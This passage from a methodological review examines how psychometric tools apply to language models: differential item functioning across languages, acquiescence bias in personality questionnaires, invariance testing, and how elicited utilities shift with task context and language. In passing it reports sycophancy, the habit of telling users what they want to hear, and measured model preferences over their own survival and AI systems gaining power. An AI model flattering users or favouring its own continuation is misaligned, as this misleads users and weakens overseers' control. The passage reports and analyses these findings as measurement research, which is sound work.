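In their main analysis, Dhar and colleagues used anchors themselves, choosing for each language the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. They used these anchors to align the scale with English, then tested the other items, correcting for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge questions had significant DIF relative to English. For the knowledge questions, the share ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The average shift in difficulty on the mathematics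 items was 1.14 logits, equivalent to about 2.7 on the Educational Testing Service scale. By comparison, only about 6% of the school test items in Maeda and Lu's study differed between boys and girls by at least 1.0 on that scale, though the test's writers had designed the items to avoid bias.

The shares for language models may be too high. The researchers chose the anchors from the same data they tested, and averages of absolute shifts include estimation error. They also tested difficulty with a model that gives every item the same discrimination, which can make DIF appear where there is none. For example, an item might have discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 in both languages, while the anchors have a = 1. For models at θ = 0 in English, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, so the simpler model estimates a difficulty of 0. If the same models are at θ = −1 in Swahili, the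 probability is 12%, and the simpler model estimates a difficulty of 1. The item appears one logit harder in Swahili although it has not changed. Such errors are most likely in the languages where models perform worst, and the study found some of its highest DIF rates in Swahili. The results make widespread DIF likely, but they don't establish how much of it comes from translation.

### When each model has its own pattern of answers

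DIF tests compare groups that the researcher has defined. Individual models can also do unusually well or badly on particular kinds of items, and a model–item interaction term can capture this. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, placed models and items on a shared two-dimensional map and estimated

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_m + β_i − distance between model m and item i

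Here θ_m is the model's overall performance and β_i is how easy the item is. If an item is near a model on the map, the model is more likely to succeed on it than its overall performance suggests.

The analysis covered 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Items with the same correct answer often clustered together. On one set of 250 yes-or-no questions, the model BgGPT got all 122 items right where the answer was "yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "no". Its 49% accuracy reflects a response bias and is almost no evidence of how well it reasons. If companion chat made models more likely to say yes, honesty items keyed "yes" would become easier in that context and items keyed "no" would become harder. A scale with equal numbers of both would limit the effect on the total score, and differential item functioning (DIF) that followed the answer key would point to response bias as the cause.

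Such biases can change rankings a lot. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other was wrong. When Luo and colleagues excluded each model's estimated tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, the researchers compared a ranking based on the models' choices of option labels, such as A or B, with one based on the text of the options. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 before the researchers adjusted for label effects and at 0.88 afterwards.

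## Do existing questionnaires measure traits in language models at all?

An invariance test compares a scale's factor structure across task contexts, so the scale needs to have a structure in at least one of them. Most evidence on whether language models' answers have such a structure comes from personality questionnaires, and some comes from value questionnaires.

### Two early studies that disagreed

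In 2023, Sühr and colleagues did not run the multigroup test because their factor model fitted the data too poorly. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 60-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and each model answered as 100 personas. A one-factor model, fitted to each trait separately, fitted GPT-4's answers best. Its average comparative fit index (CFI) was .78 when GPT-4 could see its earlier answers and .74 when it could not, below the .95 the researchers required.

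The same factor model fit the human data hardly better, with a CFI of .79. The fits differed substantially only after the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, which raised the human CFI to .90 and lowered GPT-4's to .55 and .50. A fall that large is odd, because if the narrower factors can correlate, the one-factor model is a special case in which they correlate perfectly, and adding them should barely harm the fit. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers specified or estimated the second model, so the absence of the human five-factor pattern, noted earlier, is firmer evidence.

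The same data looked reliable by the usual measure, Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation of r̄,

alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Researchers commonly accept a Cronbach's alpha above .7, but a twelve-item scale can reach .80 with an average correlation between items of only .25. When Llama 2 could see its earlier answers, its alpha was .94, yet a one-factor model fit those answers poorly (CFI = .49). The answers were correlated, but not in the pattern a single trait would produce.

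*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Elyoseph, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Four models (Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) completed it ten times each. The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality, and asked how well each item described that personality. The study fitted a separate factor model for each of the ten basic values and required both CFI and the similar Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) to exceed .90.

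| Value | CFI | TLI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | .977 | .950 | Passes |
| Self-direction | .972 | .941 | Passes |
| Tradition | .970 | .943 | Passes |
| Conformity | .968 | .940 | Passes |
| Power | .917 | .845 | Fails on TLI |
| Universalism | .869 | .803 | Fails on both |
| Benevolence | | | Did not converge |
| Achievement, hedonism, stimulation | | | Three items each, so fit is untestable |

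Elyoseph reports acceptable fit and high loadings for nine of the ten values, but only four met the study's own limits. The evidence is weak even for those four, because the 40 rows of data came from four models whose value profiles were so distinct that a statistical classifier could tell them apart. The rows therefore provide little more information about how models differ than four respondents would.

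### A larger sample and a missing structure

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found that the original items of five Big Five questionnaires were unsuitable for language models, though adapted versions could be suitable. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in total scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92.

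The first result is a problem for estimating loadings from differences between models, because the models barely differed. The second means that the questionnaire could not distinguish most of the traits that it separates in people. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. A general tendency to give the desirable answer could make several traits indistinguishable, although the correlations alone don't prove that this is the cause.

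Personas can make the answers look consistent again. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as different characters. The average alphas for the five traits were between .79 and .86, about the same as in people, but the scores hardly predicted the models' behaviour. Alphas can easily be high when something other than the trait, such as a response bias, makes answers rise and fall together.

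### Separating a trait from a response bias

A response bias is a tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one option, regardless of the item's content. Meyer and colleagues measured it in 56 models with 29 instruments, comprising five Big Five scales from a 300-item questionnaire and 24 scales and tasks on willingness to take risks. Their method depends on items worded in both directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a respondent with a bias towards agreement agrees with both.

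In the notation used so far, their response model is

x = m + k(η − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, and b is the respondent's bias. Averaging over many items removes the residual ε and leaves

forward average = η + b

reverse average = 2m − η + b

The trait's distance from the midpoint is half the difference between the forward-item and reverse-item averages, and the bias is the mean of the two averages minus the midpoint. If a model averages 4.0 on forward items and 3.0 on reverse items, and the scale's midpoint is 3, its trait estimate is 3.5 and its bias is 0.5.

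Sühr and colleagues had already measured a quantity equal to 2b on a different Big Five questionnaire. It averaged close to zero across about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 (a bias of about 0.3 points) and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (about 0.75 points). GPT-4's value was within the human range, though higher than 89% of people's.

The next step is to see how the forward and reverse averages vary across respondents. The trait pushes them in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent,

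covariance of the two averages = variance of bias − variance of trait

With enough items, each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two variances, so the correlation between them is

ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

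A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in the trait, and a correlation of +1 means that they differ only in bias. Meyer and colleagues found these correlations in the 56 models and in 20,993 people who had answered the same items:

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
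| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share was (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82) / 2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranged from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

The correlations were still between +.55 and +.74 without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, so the result doesn't depend on those models. Removing reverse items that contained a negation changed the correlations by at most .08, so misread negation doesn't explain the result either. Bias was only weakly related to size among the 46 open-weight models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but their correlations were still positive.

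Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the main cause, because it should push every model towards agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a similar split on yes-or-no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". The models with these biases included current reasoning models.

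A bias share of 84% describes differences between models, not the proportion of bias in any one model's answer. If training made every model equally calm, neuroticism would have zero variance and the bias share would be 100%, even though the models really were calm. The analysis also counts socially desirable answering as trait, because a model that answers this way agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", just as a calm model would. The high bias share is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by these scores, but weaker evidence that the models have no dispositions.

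### Why a biased scale can look reliable

Before calculating alpha, researchers recode the reverse-keyed items so that a high score always means more of the trait, which flips the sign of the bias on those items. Suppose models differ only in bias and a scale has ten items. If all ten are forward-keyed, all 45 pairs of items correlate positively. If five are reverse-keyed, 20 pairs correlate positively and 25 negatively, so the average correlation is slightly below zero. The first scale therefore has a high alpha and the second a negative one, even though the models are the same.

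Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. On scales with few or no reverse items, alphas were between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. In people the relationship was much weaker, at −.41, and balanced scales stayed reliable. They also varied whether the models saw earlier items, the method of extracting answers, and the order of the response options. The correlation for models stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten conditions.

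These results weaken a common argument for using human tests on models. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a clinical personality inventory was valid for language models partly because most alphas were around .8, as in people. It also found that scores moved in the expected direction when a prompt described a character, for example, as depressed. But alpha can't separate the trait from bias, and the change in scores shows that models can portray a described character. The inventory has built-in checks for inconsistent answers, which led the researchers to exclude Falcon-7B because it had answered "true" 96% of the time. Such checks catch extreme cases, but a bias of half a point on a five-point scale would be much less obvious.

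Value scales may not have the same problem, because Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk. The size of the bias differed even between those two, averaging 0.30 on the personality scales and 0.51 on the risk instruments. They also tested each model only in its default state and at a temperature of zero. They think random sampling is unlikely to change the result much. Personas might, because they can add real variation in the trait. A scale that measures mostly bias across 56 default models could measure mostly the trait across 56 characters played by one of those models.

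### How a bias could pass an invariance test

If all the items are keyed in the same direction, a response bias can be mistaken for a trait in every task context. This is an inference from the response model above, not an experimental result.

Suppose four honesty items are all worded so that agreement means more honesty, and 50 models are equally honest but differ in bias, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Any two items then have a covariance of 0.25, and a one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.5 on each item. If the bias varies as much in companion chat as in coding, the loadings match and the scale passes the metric test. It would pass even if the bias varied more in chat, because the extra spread would be estimated as a larger trait variance in the metric model.

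The scalar test might not detect this bias. Suppose the average bias is 0.5 points in coding and 0.2 in chat, so every item's average falls by 0.3 points from coding to chat. Because the loadings are equal, the scalar model attributes this common drop to the trait, and the researcher reports that honesty fell by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 units, although it did not change.

Real data would rarely be this simple. If honesty also varies between models and some items reflect it more than others, the single factor is a mixture of honesty and bias. If that mixture changes between contexts, the loadings change too, and the metric test could detect it. The test is most likely to miss the bias when bias dominates in both contexts, as it did in the personality data.

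Studies of people support part of this argument. Aichholzer compared educational groups on two short Big Five questionnaires, with and without a statistical control for the tendency to agree. The control had little effect on the level of invariance reached, and Aichholzer concluded that invariance testing is not a suitable way to detect group differences in that tendency. *More than just noise*, however, compared attentive and careless respondents and found a difference with the scalar test but not the metric test. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI by only .001, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by .020, which the researchers consider consistent with careless people agreeing too readily. The scalar test detected this shift because it was not the same for all items.

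### Balanced wording and a separate bias factor

The simplest remedy is to word half the items in each direction. In the honesty example, answers to all four items would still fall by 0.3 points in chat, but recoding would turn the fall on the two reverse items into a rise of the same size, so the scale average would stay the same. The scalar test would then have a good chance of failing, because the forward and reverse items would move in opposite directions.

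Balanced wording also exposes a factor that reflects bias. Before reverse-scoring, a trait factor loads positively on forward items and negatively on reverse items, while a bias factor loads positively on both. Researchers have to check these signs in the configural model, because a bias factor can have the wrong signs in both contexts and still pass the metric test.

The same logic applies to a single model across tasks. Suppose its forward average falls from 4.2 in coding to 3.8 in chat, and its reverse average rises from 2.2 to 2.4. The change in the trait is half the difference between these changes, (−0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.3. The change in bias is half their sum, (−0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.1. If both averages had fallen by 0.3, the trait estimate would not have changed. This method assumes that bias affects forward and reverse items equally.

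*Measuring single constructs by single items* warns that this assumption is unlikely to hold completely, partly because reverse items often contain negations. For honesty, the reverse of "I admit my mistakes" might be "I hide my mistakes", and training a model to avoid describing itself as deceptive may separately affect its response to the second sentence. Balanced wording therefore reduces the effect of bias but may not eliminate it.

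Another option is to give the bias its own factor:

x = τ + λη + b + ε

The loading λ is positive for forward items and negative for reverse items, while b enters every item with the same weight. A researcher can then test the loadings and intercepts while accounting for the bias. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) argues that if an unmodelled tendency to agree is the only cause of non-invariance, researchers should model that tendency and need not worry about the scale. But if all the items are keyed in the same direction and have equal loadings on honesty, honesty and b have the same loading pattern, and no analysis can tell them apart.

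D'Urso, Tijmstra and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness Is Bliss*, found that a strong tendency to agree often appears as an additional factor when a scale is balanced. A second factor in a balanced honesty scale could therefore reflect this bias rather than two parts of honesty. However, modeling agreement as a separate factor may not work for language models. Sühr and colleagues tried a model with such a factor, which fits human answers to their questionnaire well, but it did not converge in any language-model setting. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* concludes that even in human data such a factor doesn't yield clean scores for individuals, which matters when the aim is to score one particular model.

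Many existing questionnaires lack the items these checks require. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could measure agreement bias only on the two of their instruments that had both kinds of item. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier alternative, which is to reverse the response scale on half the items and leave the wording alone. Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and reversing the scale on all the items did not help. For choices between labelled options, the equivalent of balanced wording is to put the relevant answer under A in half the items and under B in the rest. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can use an input without content to estimate a model's preference for each answer, then correct for it.

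Schwartz's items all point in the same direction, but researchers usually centre value scores on each respondent's overall average, which removes any bias that adds the same amount to every item. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, calls this correction routine and shows that it is closely related to how researchers define values, as priorities relative to one another. Centring can't correct a stand-alone honesty scale, because subtracting the scale's own average would leave every model with a score of zero. It also makes the full set of items sum to zero, so their covariance matrix is not invertible and standard factor analysis can't use it.

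Correcting for a model's tendency to agree may leave scores that don't reflect any trait. A model that answers 4 to every item on a balanced five-point scale scores 4 on the forward items and 2 on the recoded reverse items, so it averages 3. In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues note that average human scores on one Big Five questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that ignored the questions could therefore appear to have a normal personality.

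### Scales built from what models write

Questionnaires designed for humans might fail on language models because the traits they measure suit people and not models. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by starting from text that models had written. One program extracted statements that expressed a value, and another named the values behind them. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers scored free answers from 33 models, each under 21 prompts that encouraged particular values. Each pairing of model and prompt counted as one respondent, for a total of 693. Grouping the scores statistically produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

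They then compared the fit of these five factors with that of Schwartz's values:

| Value system | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors from model outputs | .68 | .12 |
| Schwartz's four broad values | .56 | .10 |
| Schwartz's ten basic values | .23 | .11 |

The new system has the best CFI and the worst RMSEA, and none of the three fits acceptably by the usual standards. The comparison also favours the new system, because Ye and colleagues derived its factors from half of the data and tested them on the other half, but assigned the same value terms to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. They had also removed terms that did not load clearly, which partly explains the five factors' alphas of .72 to .96.

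Free answers avoid a preference for one end of a rating scale, but the scorer can introduce its own bias. If it tends to count certain writing styles as support for values, a model that writes in one of those styles would score higher on every value. As with other persona designs, the factors also may not describe the models' default behaviour.

Ye and colleagues measured the models' values with two sets of prompts, one based on psychological tests and one designed to provoke unsafe answers. A model's value scores from the two sets correlated at .87 on average, so its priorities were in a similar order. This is encouraging for comparisons between contexts, but two profiles can correlate highly even when the loadings or intercepts differ.

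Contreras kept the rating format but asked about language models' own habits and reverse-keyed about half of the items. The resulting five factors had alphas of at least .93, but a confirmatory factor model had a CFI of only .528. A more flexible version that let every item load on every factor had a CFI of .646 and an RMSEA of .072. Many researchers would accept that RMSEA, so the two indices lead to different conclusions about how bad the fit is.

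These factors could also reflect response bias. The alphas don't rule this out, because Contreras recoded each item by the sign of its loading rather than its intended keying, and a pure bias factor would also have a high alpha under that rule. But a single general bias could not produce five factors, and one of them, guardedness, was almost unrelated to the other four. The models' answers therefore contain more than a tendency to agree. For most of the factors, however, the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior.

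### Is poor fit normal in people too?

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object to this whole line of testing because human personality data often fail the same tests. In one cross-country comparison they cite, CFI was generally below .90 for extraversion and openness. In another, a well-known questionnaire had only configural invariance across cultures. They argue that it makes no sense to expect language models to meet a standard that people from two countries don't meet, and that a failed test is weak evidence about what models can do. They prefer measures that show gradual progress, such as whether simulated people's traits change with age as real people's do.

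Bai and colleagues are right that a low CFI alone is weak evidence against a trait. In Sühr and colleagues' data, people and GPT-4 had nearly the same one-factor CFI, and nobody concludes from the human figure that people have no personality. But Bai and colleagues study how well models play human characters, and they say explicitly that they are not studying the models' own personality. For that purpose, a rough resemblance that improves over time can be useful. A researcher who wants to say that a model is less honest in companion chat than in coding needs the scores to mean the same thing in both. Human data often fail this requirement too, which is a reason to doubt many comparisons between countries.

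The forward–reverse correlations are much harder to dismiss this way, because they don't depend on a cut-off for fit and because people and models answered the same items. The correlations were all strongly negative for people and all strongly positive for models. That difference is far larger than the differences in CFI, and it has a clear interpretation.

The positive evidence is weaker. Ye et al. and Contreras give good reasons to think models' answers have some structure, and that scales written for models may capture it better than borrowed ones. Neither has shown a factor model that fits well enough for the configural step of an invariance test. Until someone does, a researcher with a balanced value scale can begin by correlating the forward and reverse averages across models in each task context. If the correlation is positive in both contexts, the scale mostly records bias, and equal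 loadings would show only that the bias works the same way in coding and in chat.

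## How much do measured values change with the task and the language?

Questionnaires written for people fit language models poorly, so some researchers ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes instead of giving ratings. Most of the evidence on how a task changes measured values comes from these choices. The evidence on language comes mainly from translated questionnaires and scenarios.

### The claim that models have stable utilities

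Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question in both orders and estimated a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome A fluctuates from choice to choice around an average μ_A, with a standard deviation σ_A. The probability of choosing A over B is then

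P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two utilities are equal and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows.

A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts nearly all of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They conclude that language models have value systems, and they used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. By their estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

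They also checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on how they asked. They put the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions and changed the option labels. In one test they placed the question after a software bug report and a fix for it. The utilities correlated strongly in every case. The coding test comes closest to a change of task, but the choice the models were asked to make had nothing to do with the code. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the utilities, so it would still be 1 if every utility were half as large after the bug report.

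### Five contexts and 1.2 million choices

Trhlik and colleagues had models state a preference as part of a task. In one context, they added a line above the question saying that the model was writing a Reddit post, and a line below it with instructions to write the post and state a preference. The other contexts were a news article, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral prompt with only a request for a comparison. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before answering. The five models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

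In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries, two at a time. They chose which country had better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture, and also which was more democratic or had a higher life expectancy. Five models, six traits and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons between contexts. The researchers tested each with a method related to the Mantel–Haenszel test, grouping answers by the two countries in the question instead of by total score. Context significantly changed the choices in 111 comparisons, or 37%, when chance alone would produce about 15. For democracy and life expectancy, the two more factual traits, the rate was still 31%.

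To see whether smaller changes to the prompt had similar effects, they reworded the context instructions and varied the temperature for one model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task context | 22 of 60 | 37% | 3 |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% | 7.5 |

The temperature result is what we would expect by chance, and three or more significant results for wording would occur by chance about 19% of the time. A second test, which tracked each country's rank and corrected for multiple testing, did find some effect of wording. It flagged 8.9% of comparisons between wordings and 35.6% of those between contexts. However, the researchers tried only one alternative wording, and it did not change the questions about the countries.

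The 37% may understate the effect of context. The Mantel–Haenszel approach pools one odds ratio over all 105 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair counted as the first. If Kenya became more popular in vlogs, the first country would win more often in pairs where Kenya is first and less often in pairs where Kenya is second, and these shifts would partly cancel.

Trhlik and colleagues also found a pattern in the changes. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured northern countries more in the neutral context and less in vlogs. For Llama 3.3 70B, northern countries ranked 2.7 places higher than southern ones on the four matters of taste in the neutral context, but only 0.7 places higher in vlogs. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues had concluded from bare questions that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. But a bare question is itself a context,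 so its results may differ from an average over other tasks.

### A stable order with unstable details

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues reduced the list of outcomes to 50, covering human life, money, animals, the power of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. They estimated the utilities separately in each context. The rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, which supports the broad claim that models have a consistent order of preference. Nuclear war and mass extinction, for example, stayed near the bottom for every model.

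But a correlation of 0.96 leaves room for large changes. For n outcomes, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n(n² − 1))

Fourteen of the 50 outcomes concern human life, with a death prevented and a healthy year added in each of seven world regions. If these outcomes held neighbouring ranks and a new context reversed their order, the sum of squared rank changes would be 910, and ρ would still be 0.956. A model could therefore reverse all its preferences about whose life to save with little effect on the overall correlation.

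The actual changes were smaller, averaging 2.5 places out of 50. Across models, an average of 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. But each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts, and only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant.

| Model | Country comparisons that changed (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in utility ratios |
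|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68-fold |

Measured values changed least between contexts for world events. They changed more for human life, animals and self-preservation, two of which are the subjects of the most striking conclusions in *Utility Engineering*. For the human-life outcomes, Qwen's rankings in its two least similar contexts correlated at only 0.42, while the correlation between any two of Claude's contexts was at least 0.96. Some of this reordering may reflect small changes in preference, because outcomes with similar utilities easily swap ranks, but it can still affect a safety conclusion. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself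 above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and neutral contexts.

### What the 2.47-fold shift measures

The last column of the table is based on the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues compared the largest ratio across the five contexts with the smallest, ignoring signs. The median shift, averaged over the models, was 2.47-fold. The typical shift between any two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold, because the first figure compares only the extremes.

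The researchers interpret these shifts as changes in exchange rates, but a ratio of utilities needs a zero point. Choices don't supply one, since their probabilities depend only on differences between utilities. Trhlik and colleagues therefore set the utility of "no change from the current state" to zero in every context. Suppose a model finds "no change" 0.5 units more attractive in a second context, and nothing else differs. Resetting it to zero lowers every other utility by 0.5:

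| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 2 | 1.5 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference, A − B | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio, A / B | 2 | 3 |

The ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the model chooses between A and B exactly as before. "No change" is the only anchor item in this design, so a shift in it affects all 1,176 ratios between the other 49 outcomes. There is some evidence of such a shift. Trhlik and colleagues report that Mistral's choices strongly disfavored the status quo in the Reddit context. Mistral also had the most extreme results, with 5% of its ratios shifting more than 155-fold.

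Utilities near zero make ratios unstable even when the anchor barely moves. If A is at 2 and B at 0.1, the ratio of A to B is 20. If the anchor, "no change", rises by 0.05, the ratio becomes 1.95 / 0.05 = 39. If it rises by 0.2, A falls to 1.8 and B to −0.1. The absolute value of the ratio is then 18, close to the original 20, although B has gone from better than "no change" to worse.

A shift in the ratio of two utilities also doesn't imply an equal shift in price. When Trhlik and colleagues compared human life with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio shifted 1.89-fold at the median, and they infer that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. This doesn't follow if utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity, as Mazeika and colleagues found it roughly does. Suppose each tenfold increase in money adds 0.2 units of utility, so that $1 million has a utility of 1.2. If the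 utility of saving a life rises from 1.6 to 2.0, its ratio to the utility of $1 million rises only 1.25-fold, from 1.33 to 1.67. But the sum of money with the same utility as saving a life rises 100-fold, from $100 million to $10 billion.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates in a way that avoids the anchor. They fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good, and then found the quantities of two goods X and Y with equal utility:

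a_X ln N_X + b_X = a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y

Adding a constant to every utility leaves exchange rates unchanged because it affects both sides equally, but the rates are very sensitive to a change in one good alone. Suppose both slopes are 0.3 and a new context raises b_Y by 0.2. The amount of X that matches a given amount of Y then grows by a factor of e^(0.2/0.3), or about 1.95. If each σ is 1, the same shift moves a choice probability of 50% only to 56%. Exchange rates could therefore double between contexts while the utilities still correlated almost perfectly. Trhlik and colleagues could not test this for human lives because their list had only one quantity of each life-saving outcome.

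Much of the shift in ratios also came from letting models write before they answered. When Qwen had to answer at once, its median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. But in the country experiment, answering at once raised the number of significant comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B from 22 to 41. The researchers tested rewording and temperature only on the country choices, so there is no estimate of how much rewording the same context would shift the utility ratios. The changes in rank are firmer evidence of a context effect, because if only "no change" shifts, any other outcome moves by at most one place in the ranking. To measure the size of the effect, researchers could use ratios of differences, such as (A − B) / (C − D), which don't depend on the zero point or the unit.

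### Model rankings in English, Spanish and French

Language gives a different kind of context, in which the questions keep their intended meaning but every word changes. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire with an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). Each model answered every item four times in each language. These were the economic scores, with lower numbers further left:

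| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

The five models ranked differently in Spanish and French than in English. On the economic scale, four of the ten pairs of models changed order in each language. On the social scale, four pairs changed order in Spanish and five in French. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English ranking predicted the others little or no better than chance.

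Five models are too few to estimate such agreement precisely, and individual models had a large influence. All four economic reversals in Spanish involve Mistral Large, which moved from furthest right to furthest left. Some models were also nearly tied, so tiny changes could reorder them. The three OpenAI models, for example, lie within 0.07 points of one another on the English economic scale. Levy Yeyati and colleagues make the same point about GPT-4o and Mistral Large on the social scale.

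With new machine translations, 12 of the 13 shifts that had been robust to the choice of items kept their direction and stayed robust, so the shifts didn't come only from the official translations. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which had produced the four reversals. It shrank from −1.72 to −1.19.

Rewording the items had larger effects. When the researchers machine-translated each version into German and back, GPT-3.5's economic shift between English and Spanish fell from +2.13 to −0.03. In English alone, the new wording moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, although the researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. Rewording mattered much less in the country experiment, but there it changed only the instructions around the question. A paraphrase test can therefore show little change simply because it doesn't reword the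 items.

Other studies disagree about the size of language effects. According to the review by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Helwe and colleagues gave the Political Compass to 15 models in 33 languages and found that language moved the scores about two and a half times as far as an assigned nationality did. Weeber and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice tools in five European languages and found very few significant differences. They tested only the six of 15 models that passed a robustness screen, which may have excluded the models most sensitive to language.

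### Shifted scores and a mostly preserved order in Russian

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found much more agreement. Its benchmark has 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half the scenarios test secular against sacred values, and half test emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, against obedience. A model's score is the share of its answers, from 0 to 1, that favour the secular or emancipative option. Eleven models answered the same scenarios in English and Russian.

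| | Emancipative values | Secular values |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shift | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| Models that scored higher in Russian | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Rank correlation between languages | 0.90 | 0.79 |

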